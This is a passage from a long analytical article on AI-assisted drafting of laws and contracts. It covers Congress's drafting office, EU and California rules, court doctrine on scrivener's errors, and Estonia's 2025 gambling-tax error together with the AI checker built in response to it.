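| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

The office received 2,352 more requests than before in the first 60 days, then 1,092 fewer over the next 11 months, for a net increase of 1,260, or 5.7% of the earlier total. Gizmodo reported that requests were up 72% "in 2025 compared to two years earlier", without distinguishing the first 60 days from the months that followed.

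Neither figure measures the effect of AI. The early surge may have come from members asking for their bills sooner, which would fit the later decline. Politics had also changed, since one party had just gained control of both chambers and the presidency in January 2025, whereas the two parties shared power in 2023. Bill introductions were also rising before ChatGPT. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress (2015–16) and 9,709 in the 117th, a rise of 49%, and the 117th ended about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

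Counting requests could also miss the problem that Politico's sources described, because a bill that takes a lawyer three days to untangle counts the same as one that takes an hour. AI could even lower the count if aides use a chatbot for small questions and send the office only the hard ones.

*AI-Generated Bills Are Reportedly Causing Problems In The Capitol* (Moon, 2026) described the office as "swamped", as did other news reports. Yet the number of attorneys rose about 15%, from 68 in 2024 to 78, while requests rose 5.7%, so each attorney probably handles fewer requests. If the lawyers are under more strain, each request must be taking longer or other work must have grown. AI drafts could be the reason, but so could the larger share of lawyers who are still learning the job. The office could find out by recording, for each request, whether the client supplied text, whether a model wrote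 it, and how long the review took.

### Other official uses of AI

The office has been slower to adopt AI than its clients. A group of its staff is evaluating Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that the House has authorized, for tasks such as legal research. The office already has the Comparative Print Suite, software that shows how a bill would change existing law. Charlotte Lee, who helped design that software, told Politico it was "a complete incongruency" that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office's lawyers can't use commercial tools.

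Some members have built their own tools. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used one for a proposal of $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The bot searches documents and generates legislation that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires provisions in a reconciliation bill to affect the budget. Reconciliation bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The Byrd Rule is a coarse test of whether a provision belongs in a bill, because a tax credit written into the wrong part of the tax code still affects the budget and would probably comply with the rule.

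FiscalNote sells a similar product, PolicyNote, which helps draft legislation and policy reports and tracks bills, and the company claims clients in all three branches of the federal government, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. FiscalNote has not disclosed which public bodies use it. The US Department of Transportation has reportedly used Google's Gemini to write rules, and New Zealand has tested AI-written explanatory notes.

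Using a model to draft explanatory notes also carries risk because the notes, though not law, are evidence of what a provision was supposed to do. In the UK, a mismatch with the explanatory memorandum exposed the disability benefit rule that wrongly covered Scotland. If a model had written that memorandum from the text of the rule, it might well have written that the rule covered Scotland, and the two documents would have matched. A note can help catch such errors only if its author, whether a person or a model, works from the policy instructions.

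Models have also struggled to summarize bills accurately. Legis1 reports that the Congressional Research Service found that less than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its accuracy standards. The service's director, Karen Donfried, discussed the results at a House hearing in June 2026 and said that AI could not yet replace human expertise in legislative analysis. The figure depends on how strict the standards are, and it doesn't measure errors in drafting. Drafting may be harder, though, because a summarizer has the full bill to work from, while a drafter has to add text that isn't there yet. Newer models may do better, and FedScoop reports that the service plans to test five AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in fiscal year 2027.

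### Disclosure rules, a ban and the case for AI

According to Transformer, no regulations limit the use of AI to write laws or require a human to draft them. Congress has internal guidance, which grew out of a private meeting in 2024 between about 150 chiefs of staff, House officers and AI experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed an aide who uses Claude to run his office's communications budget and is unsure what the rules allow.

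*Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament plans stricter rules and that officials there are worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. Metsola, the Parliament's president, told members in November 2026 that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for debating it with colleagues, and that the public should know when lawmakers have used AI. Its secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, which the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove. As in the Washington complaint, producing the text took far less effort than checking it.

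The planned rules would require people to be open about AI use, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and check all work before it goes out. Rules from 2024 already require staff to label AI-assisted work, but not members. The Parliament may have to amend its rules of procedure to bind members.

A label could help a drafting office decide which texts to read most closely, and it would let someone compare the error rates of labeled and unlabeled amendments, but it would not show a reviewer where the error is. The duty to check is harder to assess because its effect depends heavily on how the check is done. Looking up every citation would catch references to nonexistent laws, but it would miss an amendment that cites a real law and changes the wrong article.

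A California lawmaker wants to go further and amend the state constitution to ban the use of AI to draft legislation. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," the lawmaker said, according to an NPR report published by WCBE (2026) on December 7, 2026. The democratic argument for the proposal, that elected people should decide what the law says, holds even if models draft well. The proposal is weaker as a way to prevent errors. AI-written text carries no reliable mark, and a lobbyist can email a chatbot's draft to an aide who never learns where it came from. A ban might also make people hide their use of AI, so a drafting office would lose its best reason to be suspicious. People would also still misplace provisions by hand, as the drafters of the 1916 banking law did.

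Legislators who use AI tend to defend it as ordinary office practice. Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism in June 2026 over an amendment summary that Claude had generated. "Not a shocker. Most staff use it," she replied. She said she had not used AI for the amendment itself, and later that she had told her staff to double-check. Common use does not show that the results are good, and speed is a more practical reason to use AI. The Office of the Legislative Counsel has backlogs, and Burke told Congress in 2025 that heavy workloads limit its time for drafting sessions, so an aide who can get an AI draft in a minute will not always wait for a lawyer.

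Representative Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the chamber's operations, doubted that developing legislation quickly with AI was "good, necessarily", but said "that's the world we're living in". Ballou thinks AI can help lawmakers process information but cannot replace the art of drafting.

TaxProf Blog makes a better case for AI assistance by separating the tool from the way people use it. Most of the trouble comes when a model is the only step between an idea and a bill. A model could instead take over part of Hussey's role by prompting staff for details before it drafts anything. For a carers' tax break, it would prompt them to decide whether the help should reach people who owe no tax, whether DC and tribal nations are included, and which existing section the rule should join. The staff would have to make those decisions themselves, and the office's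 lawyers could compare the recorded answers with the text. According to the blog, the main difficulty is designing such a process and persuading lawmakers to use it.

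## Whether courts would correct an error that a machine wrote

Some misplaced provisions will get past the drafting office, or past the lawyers on a contract, and end up in front of a judge. By early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on one in a contract, will or bill that a language model drafted. The best guide is therefore the existing doctrine, and there is a fairly simple argument that it will fail:

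1. Courts correct only errors that are clear.
2. A misplaced provision by a fluent drafter looks deliberate, so the error is not clear.
3. Language models are fluent drafters, and people will use them for a great deal of legal text.
4. Courts will therefore enforce many machine-made errors as written.

For statutes, it is nearly true that courts correct only clear errors. American judges look for an error that is "absolutely clear" and English judges have to be "abundantly sure", though in both countries an error may become clear only after long argument. For contracts, that claim leaves out rectification (reformation in the US), which lets a party prove the mistake with evidence from outside the document even if the text itself does not look wrong.

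How many errors courts would enforce depends on error rates that nobody has measured. If models misplace fewer provisions than people do, courts might enforce fewer errors overall even while correcting a smaller share of them. Most of the argument depends on the remaining claim, that a fluent misplaced provision looks deliberate.

### What polished drafting proves

Judges can reasonably treat polished text as a sign of care as long as it takes care to produce. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein suggest in *Generative Misinterpretation* that smooth legal prose may no longer be a "meaningful guarantee" of substance. They are criticizing judges who use models to interpret the law, and are more hopeful about supervised models drafting contracts, but the point applies to drafting too.

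Some invented figures show how much difference it makes. Suppose that one in five odd provisions is a slip. With human drafters, suppose that deliberate provisions read smoothly 90% of the time and slips only 30%, because slips often leave a stray word or a broken list. If an odd provision reads smoothly, the chance that it is a slip is then

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.8\times 0.9}\approx 8\%.$$

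If a model wrote the text, and intended and mistaken provisions both read smoothly 95% of the time, smooth wording leaves the chance of a mistake at 20%. So a judge who knows that a model wrote the provision should not take its smoothness as a sign that somebody chose it. But a 20% chance of a mistake falls far short of a clear error, so the provision would still stand.

The judge may not know whether a person or a machine wrote a provision, since AI text carries no reliable mark. In an English contract case, the judge reads the words against the background knowledge available to both parties, which may not include one side's private use of a chatbot.

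Machine drafting may also remove the small defects that reveal a slip. A Delaware dispute over payments to the property manager Scion gives an example. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw, Scion was to receive a share of the profits only after the investors got their capital back. In June 2007 a junior lawyer for ASB, the investors' adviser, left one level of that payment out of a draft. Scion's side pointed out the gap, and the next day she inserted the missing paragraph one place too early, ahead of the return of capital. Nobody commented, and she later copied the list into two more contracts. The only sign of the error in the text was a stray "; and" in the middle of the list.

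A language model rewriting that list would very probably have put the "and" in the right place. It would probably also have supplied the missing "or" that made everyone suspect a mistake in *Lamie*. The argument is therefore right that these errors will be harder to see, even though polished wording is poor evidence that anyone intended them.

### Conflict with the rest of the document

A sentence can read well and still conflict with other provisions, and that conflict can make the error clear. The Supreme Court relied almost entirely on evidence of this kind when it restored the 1916 insurance power. Machine-drafted text may contain such evidence too, since researchers have found that models contradict themselves across long texts.

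In the invented supply agreement, the cap on liability for defective goods is in clause 9.4, under Confidentiality, and applies to "this Article". Suppose that clause 12.3, under Liability, reads "The cap in clause 12.2 does not apply to fraud", but clause 12.2 is about delivery dates. Article 12 is evidently missing a cap, and clause 9.4 is a cap on its own in an odd place, so moving it to Article 12 would solve both problems. With that evidence, a judge could well be sure enough of both the mistake and the repair to correct the error.

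Now suppose the only clue is a clause requiring the Supplier to insure against defective goods up to twelve months' fees. That suggests the parties expected a cap on such losses, but it fits two repairs equally well. A judge could move the cap to Article 12, or change "this Article" to "this Agreement", which would cap losses from leaks as well. The judge would probably leave clause 9.4 alone, as the judges in *Lamie* left the statute alone when they could not tell which of two mistakes Congress had made.

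This reply works best for long documents that address the same point more than once, because a two-line amendment offers very little to compare. A model asked to make a draft consistent may also delete clause 12.3 because clause 12.2 contains no cap. The document would then be consistent but wrong, and the best evidence of the error would be gone.

### Legislators who did not write the words

When a court corrects a statute, it aims to carry out what the legislature meant. A court could still do this if a machine chose the words, because legislators already enact text that they did not write. *The Staffer's Error Doctrine* (Cross, 2019) draws on interviews with congressional staff and on Cross's six years of drafting federal statutes. It found that members of Congress usually learn about a bill from short memos and briefings. Summaries for some members must fit on one page, and sometimes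 a member gets only a voting recommendation on a notecard. Members approve a bill's purposes, which staff turn into text.

Cross thinks this division of labor explains the doctrine of scrivener's error. Justice Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner gave two traditional reasons for letting courts correct punctuation. Clerks and printers put it in, and legislators who heard bills read aloud could not notice it. By the same reasoning, Cross argues, courts should now be able to check everything that members leave to staff, which means the whole text. He proposes three steps, modeled on *King v. Burwell*:

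1. The court identifies the statute's main policy goals.
2. It considers whether the disputed words, applied as written, would sabotage those goals.
3. If they would, it decides whether the court has misunderstood the goals or the staff made a drafting error.

Cross wrote before chatbots, but his reasoning easily extends to them. If a staffer has a model draft the text, the elected members are one step further from the words, so there is more reason to check the words against what the members approved. A model given the old statute but not the policy instructions would be in much the same position as the uninformed drafter whom Justice Souter blamed for the 1916 quotation marks.

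Yet the proposal would not fix most misplaced provisions, because Cross sets a high bar for sabotage that a mere anomaly does not meet. An exemption for charities in the wrong section would be an anomaly. The 39-year depreciation period for renovations in the 2017 tax law was probably one too, since the rest of that law worked without the correction. Cross reasons that staff have authority to fill in the details of policy, so an odd exception may be a choice they were entitled to make.

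That reason is weaker when a model wrote the words, because Congress has delegated no policy choices to models, so one could argue for a lower bar for correcting the error. But a staffer who reads the model's draft and keeps it has arguably made the choice. A court would also have to find out which sentences the model wrote.

Courts would also find it harder to tell whether the drafting was at fault. In *King*, the Court had plenty of evidence of hurried work, including loose use of the disputed phrases elsewhere in the Act. Former Senator Jeff Bingaman later said that, as far as he knew, nobody had noticed the wording. A bill that a model had polished throughout might contain an equally serious error but show far fewer signs of haste.

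Textualists have a more basic objection. The legal scholar John Manning argues that legislation comes out of untidy compromises, so a provision that looks inconsistent often accurately records a bargain, and a judge who corrects it undoes that bargain. A sentence that a model produced and nobody discussed doesn't reflect a bargain, but judges can rarely tell this from the text.

Manning also holds that nobody can know what Congress collectively intended, so judges should assume that it meant what its words ordinarily mean. He takes that assumption from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Cross points out that Raz allowed an exception where something explains how the speaker failed to say what he intended. A saved prompt, compared with the model's draft, could be an unusually good explanation of that kind.

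### Whether anyone has to have meant the words

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, doubt the view, held by many legal philosophers, that a text becomes law only because an author with authority intended it to. They argue that language models have no intentions, and yet machine-written law exists. In November 2023 a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that the city council had adopted an act written entirely by ChatGPT from his 49-word prompt.

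In a case like that, the person who writes the prompt intends to make law and to get a text that serves a certain purpose, but there is "no determinable intention behind the words generated by the AI". Rabanos and Spaić conclude that a text can be law without an author's intention if it has gone through the right procedure and people use it as law. Its readers, especially judges, decide what it means.

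If nobody meant anything by the words of a machine-written law, scrivener's errors in it are harder to define. A judge might reason that an exemption for charities is in the section on record-keeping because a council enacted it there, and that there is no other intended meaning to recover.

They disagree with Cross less than it seems, though, because Cross also thinks that members seldom have any intention about particular words. Members still have purposes when a machine drafts the text. A sponsor who asked for an exemption from fees wanted one, whatever the model wrote, so a judge can compare the provision with that request and find it misplaced. Lord Nicholls's conditions in *Inco Europe* fit this approach, because they do not depend on Parliament's exact words.

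When nobody decided the point, as when an aide asks only for "a tax break for carers", no purpose is precise enough to compare with the text. Rabanos and Spaić's description seems better here, since a judge who reads the provision either way is choosing a meaning for it. They concede that the content of such a law may seem unbearably indeterminate.

The purpose must also be the legislature's. The Porto Alegre councilman hid ChatGPT's role until after the vote because he thought the council would otherwise never have voted on the proposal. His prompt would be good evidence of what he wanted, but not of what the other members approved. A committee report that members could read before voting is much better evidence of what they approved.

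### A clause that neither side wrote or read

For a contract, the equivalent question is what the parties' common intention can be if neither of them wrote the clause or read it closely. *Scion* helps answer this, although people made all the mistakes in it. The executives had settled the payments by email in industry shorthand, such as "20% over an 8%", meaning the manager gets 20% of the profits above an 8% return. ASB's president admitted that he had not read the contract carefully, and his investment committee approved it from an internal memo whose description of the payments matched the emails. The emails showed the common intention, and the court changed the contract to match them.

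A court could do the same with a clause that software wrote. If the Buyer and the Supplier had agreed by email to cap liability for defective goods but not for leaks, it would not matter that neither side had looked at clause 9.4. But there are three difficulties.

Reformation for a one-sided mistake depends on the other side knowing about it. Scion's co-founder had read the list, realized that the payment was in the wrong place and kept quiet. If both companies leave the reading to software, neither may notice the mistake, and the mistaken party would then have to prove a shared intention instead.

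There may also be no earlier agreement on the point. If one side asks a model for "a standard supply agreement" and the other signs it, neither may ever have considered the cap. The cap's position is then hard to call a mistake, and there are no earlier agreed terms for rectification to restore.

Even a party that did reach an understanding may fail to prove it. In *Greenberg v. BCV Social*, a Delaware case, the founder of a marketing company said he and the other side had agreed his share options would be "guaranteed". After a three-day trial in July 2025, the judge found no clear and convincing evidence of this and refused reformation.

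Another Delaware opinion, *Kingfishers v. Finesse*, shows that a contract can be clear and still mean the reverse of what a party expected. The investor expected to pay 30% of the price that later investors would pay. The six-page agreement set a "discount rate" of 70%, which meant paying 70% of that price, so the same money would buy fewer than half as many shares. Nobody at the investor had read the agreement. The judge found it unambiguous, so the investor had to rely on what it said the two sides had agreed at a meeting.

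The *Scion* court held that failing to read a contract does not bar reformation unless the party's fault amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. Failing to read does stop a party from escaping the contract altogether. So a company that never read a machine's clause can ask a Delaware court to restore the deal it made, but not to release it from the deal. ASB's president had read the first contract in the series in full and relied on advisers to tell him of changes, so it is uncertain whether the rule would cover a company in which nobody read anything.

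### Prompts, drafts and term sheets as evidence

Terms that the parties exchanged, in a term sheet or an email, are the best evidence because they show what both sides accepted. Unless there was an earlier binding contract, English courts now look for a common intention that the parties communicated to each other. A prompt is weaker evidence of that because the other side usually never saw it. It can still prove one side's mistake or help to explain a vague email. It can also hurt the party that wrote it. A Supplier who had typed "cap our liability wherever you can" would struggle to show that clause 9.4 was an accident.

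Earlier drafts can show when a provision moved and why. In *Scion* the judge could follow the missing paragraph from one day's draft to the next. He found that Scion, in its message about the gap, had asked for an accurate record of the agreed terms, not a new deal. A chat history could be just as informative if it showed that the cap was in Article 12 until someone told the model to shorten the agreement.

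Running the prompt again would prove much less. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that small changes to a model, its settings or its input could dramatically change its answers to legal questions. If the model put the cap in Article 9 in three runs out of a hundred, that would show only that such a slip can happen.

Courts have not settled whether one side can obtain the other's prompts. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* (2026) warns, based on the February 2026 federal ruling in *United States v. Heppner*, that documents a client makes with a public AI tool may not be privileged, even if the client later gives them to a lawyer. But The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and work product for a lawsuit. That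 protection should matter less for drafting, since people normally write a contract before they have a dispute to prepare for.

Courts have already used chats as evidence of what someone was trying to do. AI the News That's Fit to Prompt (2026), in *CEO Uses ChatGPT to Void $250M Contract, Loses in Court*, reports that a Delaware judge cited the chatbot use of the chief executive of Krafton, a games company, in a ruling on his plan to avoid paying a $250 million bonus. Chats could matter even more for wills, because the person who knew what the text should achieve is dead. *Is Using Artificial Intelligence to Plan Your Will Safe?* (ElderLawAnswers) warns that other people may be able to obtain a person's chats and use them to argue about what the person meant. That would help a relative trying to prove that a gift ended up in the wrong clause.

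### A Dutch marriage without the required declaration

The court decision closest to an AI drafting error concerns a wedding in Zwolle, in the Netherlands, on April 19, 2025, at which a friend of the couple officiated. Article 1:67 of the Dutch Civil Code requires the spouses to declare that they accept each other and will fulfill the duties the law attaches to marriage. The friend's light-hearted text asked them about supporting and teasing each other but left out the legal duties. The Overijssel district court struck out the marriage at the public prosecutor's request. Buren (2026), a law firm that translated the judgment into Japanese, dates it to January 5, 2026.

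Arab News' *Dutch couple's marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026) reports that the couple argued they had intended to marry whatever the wording. The judge ruled against them, finding that they had not made the declaration the law requires. The error was the omission of a legal formality, not a misplaced provision, so the case is little guide to contracts, where courts do look for what the parties intended. It is more relevant to wills, which in many countries are invalid without certain formalities.

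Accounts of the AI's part in the wedding differ. The judgment attributes the text to ChatGPT, and CP24 (2026) reports that the friend used it to help compose the vows. In NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), the couple say that the friend wrote the text himself and only asked the chatbot whether it was legally valid. If so, a human made the error and the AI at most failed to catch it. The city's registrar also missed it, telling a guest who raised the problem on the day that the ceremony was fine. The couple have since remarried.

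### Who bears the loss

If a court refuses to correct a contract, the party hurt by the misplaced provision bears the loss first, and that loss can be large. In one of the *Scion* ventures, the investors had put in $47.3 million and Scion, the manager, $479,000. The property was worth only $35.5 million when Scion asked to be bought out. Scion claimed $1.83 million under the contract as written. With the provision in its proper place, it would have been owed about $348,000.

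The investors could seek a remedy from their lawyers. After ASB warned of a malpractice claim, its law firm, DLA Piper, ran the lawsuit free of charge. The trial judge ordered Scion to pay more than $3.2 million in legal fees, but the Supreme Court reversed the award because the contract covered only fees that a party had "incurred". Scion lost its windfall when the court reformed the contract, but DLA Piper bore the cost of the lawsuit.

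A lawyer who adopts a model's draft is probably in much the same position as DLA Piper, which had to answer for a junior associate who admitted she had not understood the payment provisions. Someone who uses a chatbot instead of a lawyer can end up with the same mistake but no firm or insurer to answer for it.

Claims against the software supplier look difficult. Suppliers' standard terms commonly warn users to check the output and limit the supplier's liability. There is also a reasonable argument that the user should bear the loss, because the user knows what was agreed and can easily check the clause against it, while a supplier whose model never received the term sheet could not have caught the error. That argument is weaker if the supplier sells a tool for checking contracts against their term sheets and the tool does not flag clause 9.4.

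When a statute contains an error, there is usually nobody to sue, and the people it governs bear the loss until the legislature acts, as American restaurants and shops did for 27 months. In 2023 Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced an AI bill that he had drafted with ChatGPT. The bill addressed blame but not compensation, and Rabanos and Spaić quote its section 3, under which any errors "should not be attributed to the language model but rather to its human authors".

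## Estonia's gambling tax error and the AI checker it led to

A drafting error in Estonia cost the state tax revenue, unlike the mistake in the 2017 American tax law, which cost businesses money. On December 3, 2025, the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed an Act to lower the tax on remote gambling, most of it online, from 6% to 4% in steps ending in 2029. One extra word in the provision setting the 2026 rate left online casinos with none of this tax to pay. People drafted the Act, but the case is relevant to machine-drafted text because it prompted Luukas Ilves, a former government technology chief, to build an AI checker for Estonian bills.

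### One word in the 2026 rate

Section 1 of Estonia's Gambling Tax Act lists what is taxable, and section 6 sets the rates. In Riigi Teataja's *Hasartmängumaksu seadus*, the official gazette's text of the Act, point 5 of section 1(1) covers the money operators take from remote games of chance (such as online slots and roulette) and games of skill, after deducting winnings. Point 7 of section 6 sets the rate for that money.

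The December law, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025) (an Act amending the Gambling Act and other laws), rewrote point 7 four times, once for each year's rate. In translation, the four versions are:

| From January 1 | Point 7 of section 6 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5% of the games-of-skill amount in section 1(1), point 5 |
| 2027 | 5% of the amount in section 1(1), point 5 |
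| 2028 | 4.5% of the amount in section 1(1), point 5 |
| 2029 | 4% of the amount in section 1(1), point 5 |

Only the 2026 version contains the word *osavusmängu*, "of a game of skill". The correct versions refer to point 5, which covers both games of skill and games of chance. Several news reports described the error as missing words because the 2026 text did not mention games of chance, but the correct versions don't mention them either.

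The cross-reference therefore cited the right provision number but covered only half of the provision. Online slots were still listed as taxable but had no rate. The error is easy to miss because the 2026 rates in the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Gambling tax* include separate charges for gambling machines and gambling tables, so someone who saw a rate for remote games of skill could easily assume that another line covered games of chance. The tax board's own table repeated the faulty wording.

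The 2026 rate was also in a different section from the later rates. Section 2 sets the later rates by amending the Gambling Tax Act directly. Section 3 sets the 2026 rate by amending a 2023 amending Act, presumably because a change that Act made to the same points had not yet taken effect. The faulty word is therefore inside two sets of quotation marks, and a reader had to compare the two sections to notice that it appeared only once.

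### Out in November, back for the second reading

According to Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the amendments, the Ministry of Finance needlessly added "skill games" in a comment in September 2025 (ERR News, *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*). In his account, a correction in November took the phrase out, but the version prepared for the second reading put it back, and parliament passed that version.

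Someone had therefore corrected the error before the bill became law, but the correction got lost. Tein blamed the ministry's officials. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, who had opposed the bill, blamed parliament. Members had introduced the bill themselves, and Ligi said such mistakes were more likely because it had not gone through the usual rounds of approval.

The bill still had many readers, including ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the President's office, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article that draws on an interview with Ilves. The committee did attend to technical details. The Riigikogu's *Muudatusettepanekute loetelu* (2025), the list of amendments for the second reading on November 19, includes a correction to a misplaced provision. The bill had put a rule on how players must pay for remote bets into the general definition of "bet",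 and the committee moved it to the section on remote gambling. The committee also removed a reference to a paragraph that the bill was about to repeal. But it dropped a scheme for suspending gambling permits because it had no time to analyze the scheme properly.

### Discovery and correction

In January 2026 Aivar Kokk, an opposition member of the Finance Committee, told the public broadcaster ERR that online casinos were untaxed for the year. SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (January 13, 2026) reports that he said the problem had already come up in committee.

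Tein introduced a corrective bill the next day. The resulting act, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), has one operative sentence, which removes the word *osavusmängu* from point 7. Parliament passed it on February 10 and it took effect on March 1, so the error was in force for 59 days. The governing parties wanted the correction and an opposition member had pointed out the error, so the bill avoided the deadlock that delayed the American renovation fix.

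But Congress could backdate its repair, which lowered people's taxes. Backdating the Estonian repair would have taxed casinos for months when the law gave no rate, and parliament did not try to do so. Tein still had to defend making a quick change for the future. In the memorandum to his bill, the Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu juurde* (2026), he noted that Estonian law generally requires at least six months between the passing of a tax law and its start, and argued that correcting a technical mistake justified an exception.

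The faulty Act had not allowed six months either. It took effect 29 days after parliament passed it and two days after the official gazette published it. A longer wait would have given the tax board and the casinos' lawyers, who had to apply the rate, a chance to notice that the Act left games of chance without one.

A court might have been able to correct the error without a new law. The later rates, the list of taxable items and the stated purpose of the Act all indicate the same mistake and the same repair, which is roughly what Lord Nicholls required in *Inco Europe*. Even a gambling operator's lawyer, quoted in SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax*, said that the exemption was "universally understood as a clerical error". Tein's memorandum described the equal rate as the true meaning and the unequal one as an interpretation that the wording allowed. But a judge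 would have had to impose a tax by ignoring a word that parliament enacted, and the government did not pursue the tax for January and February.

### Three figures for one loss

Published estimates of the cost differ mainly because they cover different periods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, gives about €2 million a month, while SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* gives about €4 million. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* includes a forecast of about €27 million in remote gambling tax revenue for 2026, or €2.25 million a month.

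| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About €2 million | One month without the tax |
| About €4 million | January and February, when the error was in force |
| About €27 million | The whole of 2026, if parliament had left the error in place |

WIRED's headline gave a larger sum than €4 million, probably because it counted a full year's tax. The full-year figure would have been a reasonable estimate of the risk in January, but the two-month figure is the better estimate of the loss.

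These figures exclude the cost of the deliberate rate cut. Focus Gaming News' *Estonian gambling tax cut passed by parliament* reports a Finance Ministry estimate that the cut could reduce gambling tax receipts by €6 million in 2026, rising to €13 million in 2029. On those estimates, the cut costs more in its first year than the mistake did.

The missing money was meant for culture and sports. Some operators offered to keep paying, but the ministry said voluntary payments could not legally count as tax. SBC News (2026) reports that the government encouraged the payments anyway and that the state had made up the shortfall by August 2026.

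### The dismissal of an adviser

In March 2026 the Riigikogu Chancellery, the parliament's administrative office, dismissed Piia Schultz, a long-serving adviser who had handled the text of the bill. It accused her of negligence and of damaging the parliament's reputation by speaking to the press. She called the mistake "terrible" in SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026), but planned to challenge her dismissal in court. The Chancellery's director, Antero Habicht, said the error had triggered the disciplinary proceedings but was not the only reason for her dismissal, according to SBC News' *Estonia iGaming hub plans hit roadblock as long-serving adviser dismissed*.

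The case for holding her responsible rests on her role. Külli Taro told ERR News' *Expert* that a committee adviser has to make sure the text matches the amendments and the legislators' wishes. Members of parliament need not be lawyers, so somebody else has to do this. After the second reading, only technical corrections were possible, and the adviser had more than a week to review the text and compare it with the November correction.

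But Taro also said that the error came from the ministry's proposals and that such problems always have more than one cause. The speaker of parliament, Lauri Hussar, had advised against the dismissal, and some members collected signatures to have her reinstated.

Whatever a court decides about her conduct, dismissing the last person to handle a text is a poor way to prevent the next error. The word got through because a correction disappeared between versions, and a new adviser with the same files could lose one in the same way. Officials who expect to lose their jobs over mistakes may also be less willing to report them. The Chancellery learned of this error from an ERR article, a week after someone first noticed it, and another month's delay would have cost Estonia a further €2 million.

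It still makes sense to keep one person responsible for the final text. Otherwise, ministry lawyers, committee members and the President's office could all assume that somebody else has compared the versions, leaving nobody to do it. Naming one person makes the comparison someone's job, but that person also needs enough time and a record of every agreed change.

### A test with a known answer

When Ilves saw the news, he wondered whether AI would have caught the error. He gave the existing law and the newly passed amendment to Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and asked whether there were inconsistencies. He recalled in *From Slip-Up to Solution*, "Both of them immediately found the problem". He concluded that the people involved in the bill either hadn't thought of using such tools or had used the wrong prompts.

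The result shows that the error could be found from two documents, even though many trained readers had missed it. It is much weaker evidence that a model would have caught the error in November 2025, because Ilves already knew that the documents contained a serious error and could recognize the right answer. An official checking the bill before the vote would have had a list of possible problems and no way to know which one would cost €2 million a month. Either model might also have found the news reports if it could search the web.

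One case also gives little evidence of how often a checker succeeds. A checker that finds only one such error in twenty would pass a single test 5% of the time, so one success cannot rule out a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a checker finds at least 90% of errors, it would need 29 successes in a row, because $0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$. Using two models adds little evidence, since both had the same error to find.

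The test did not count false alarms either, and asking a model for inconsistencies makes it more likely to report false ones. The UK committee that examines ministers' rules found defective drafting in about one instrument in 27. Suppose Estonian bills had the same rate, so that 10 of 270 were defective. A checker that caught 9 of the 10, but also gave serious warnings about one in five of the 260 sound bills, would give 61 warnings, 52 of them false. An official who checked the first dozen warnings and found perhaps two real errors might well stop reading the rest.

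Hindsight distorts people's judgment in the same way. Once everyone knows which word was wrong, a model that points to it looks impressive and an adviser who missed it looks careless. But the adviser had to find it in six pages of amendments, where the committee had already asked for dozens of other changes.

A fairer test would use three successive versions of the bill, the first with the extra word, the second corrected and the third with the word restored. Someone could give all three to a model, mixed with other bills and without any hint, and count every warning. A useful checker would flag the rate in the two faulty versions but not in the corrected one. Researchers make similar comparisons on a larger scale by planting errors in documents, but a genuine error has the advantage that nobody designed it to be found.

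### How Apsakaleidja reads a bill

Ilves then built a tool to check every bill, called Apsakaleidja, roughly "blunder finder". The Riigikogu publishes draft bills as open data, which software can collect automatically. Ilves, who is not a programmer, described what he wanted to Lovable, a platform on which AI writes the code, and had a working prototype within minutes. Tuning it took three or four hours over a day. The hardest part was getting complete bills from the parliament's system before the connection timed out.

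Ilves posted the tool at seven the next morning. Prime Minister Kristen Michal shared it within two hours, and Ilves demonstrated it on national television that evening.

Apsakaleidja has a language model read each bill and look for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended legal consequences. Its report groups the possible problems under logic, impact and systematic coherence, and gives each a risk rating. The model assigns these ratings from a simple prompt to judge severity, and no person reviews them. Ilves called the tool a rough beta and admitted that some of its "high risk" warnings were "very pedantic".

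A more serious limit is that the first version read only the draft bills and not the laws they amend. Ilves had set up the comparison between the two by hand in his test, so the success of Claude and Gemini is not evidence that Apsakaleidja would have found the same error.

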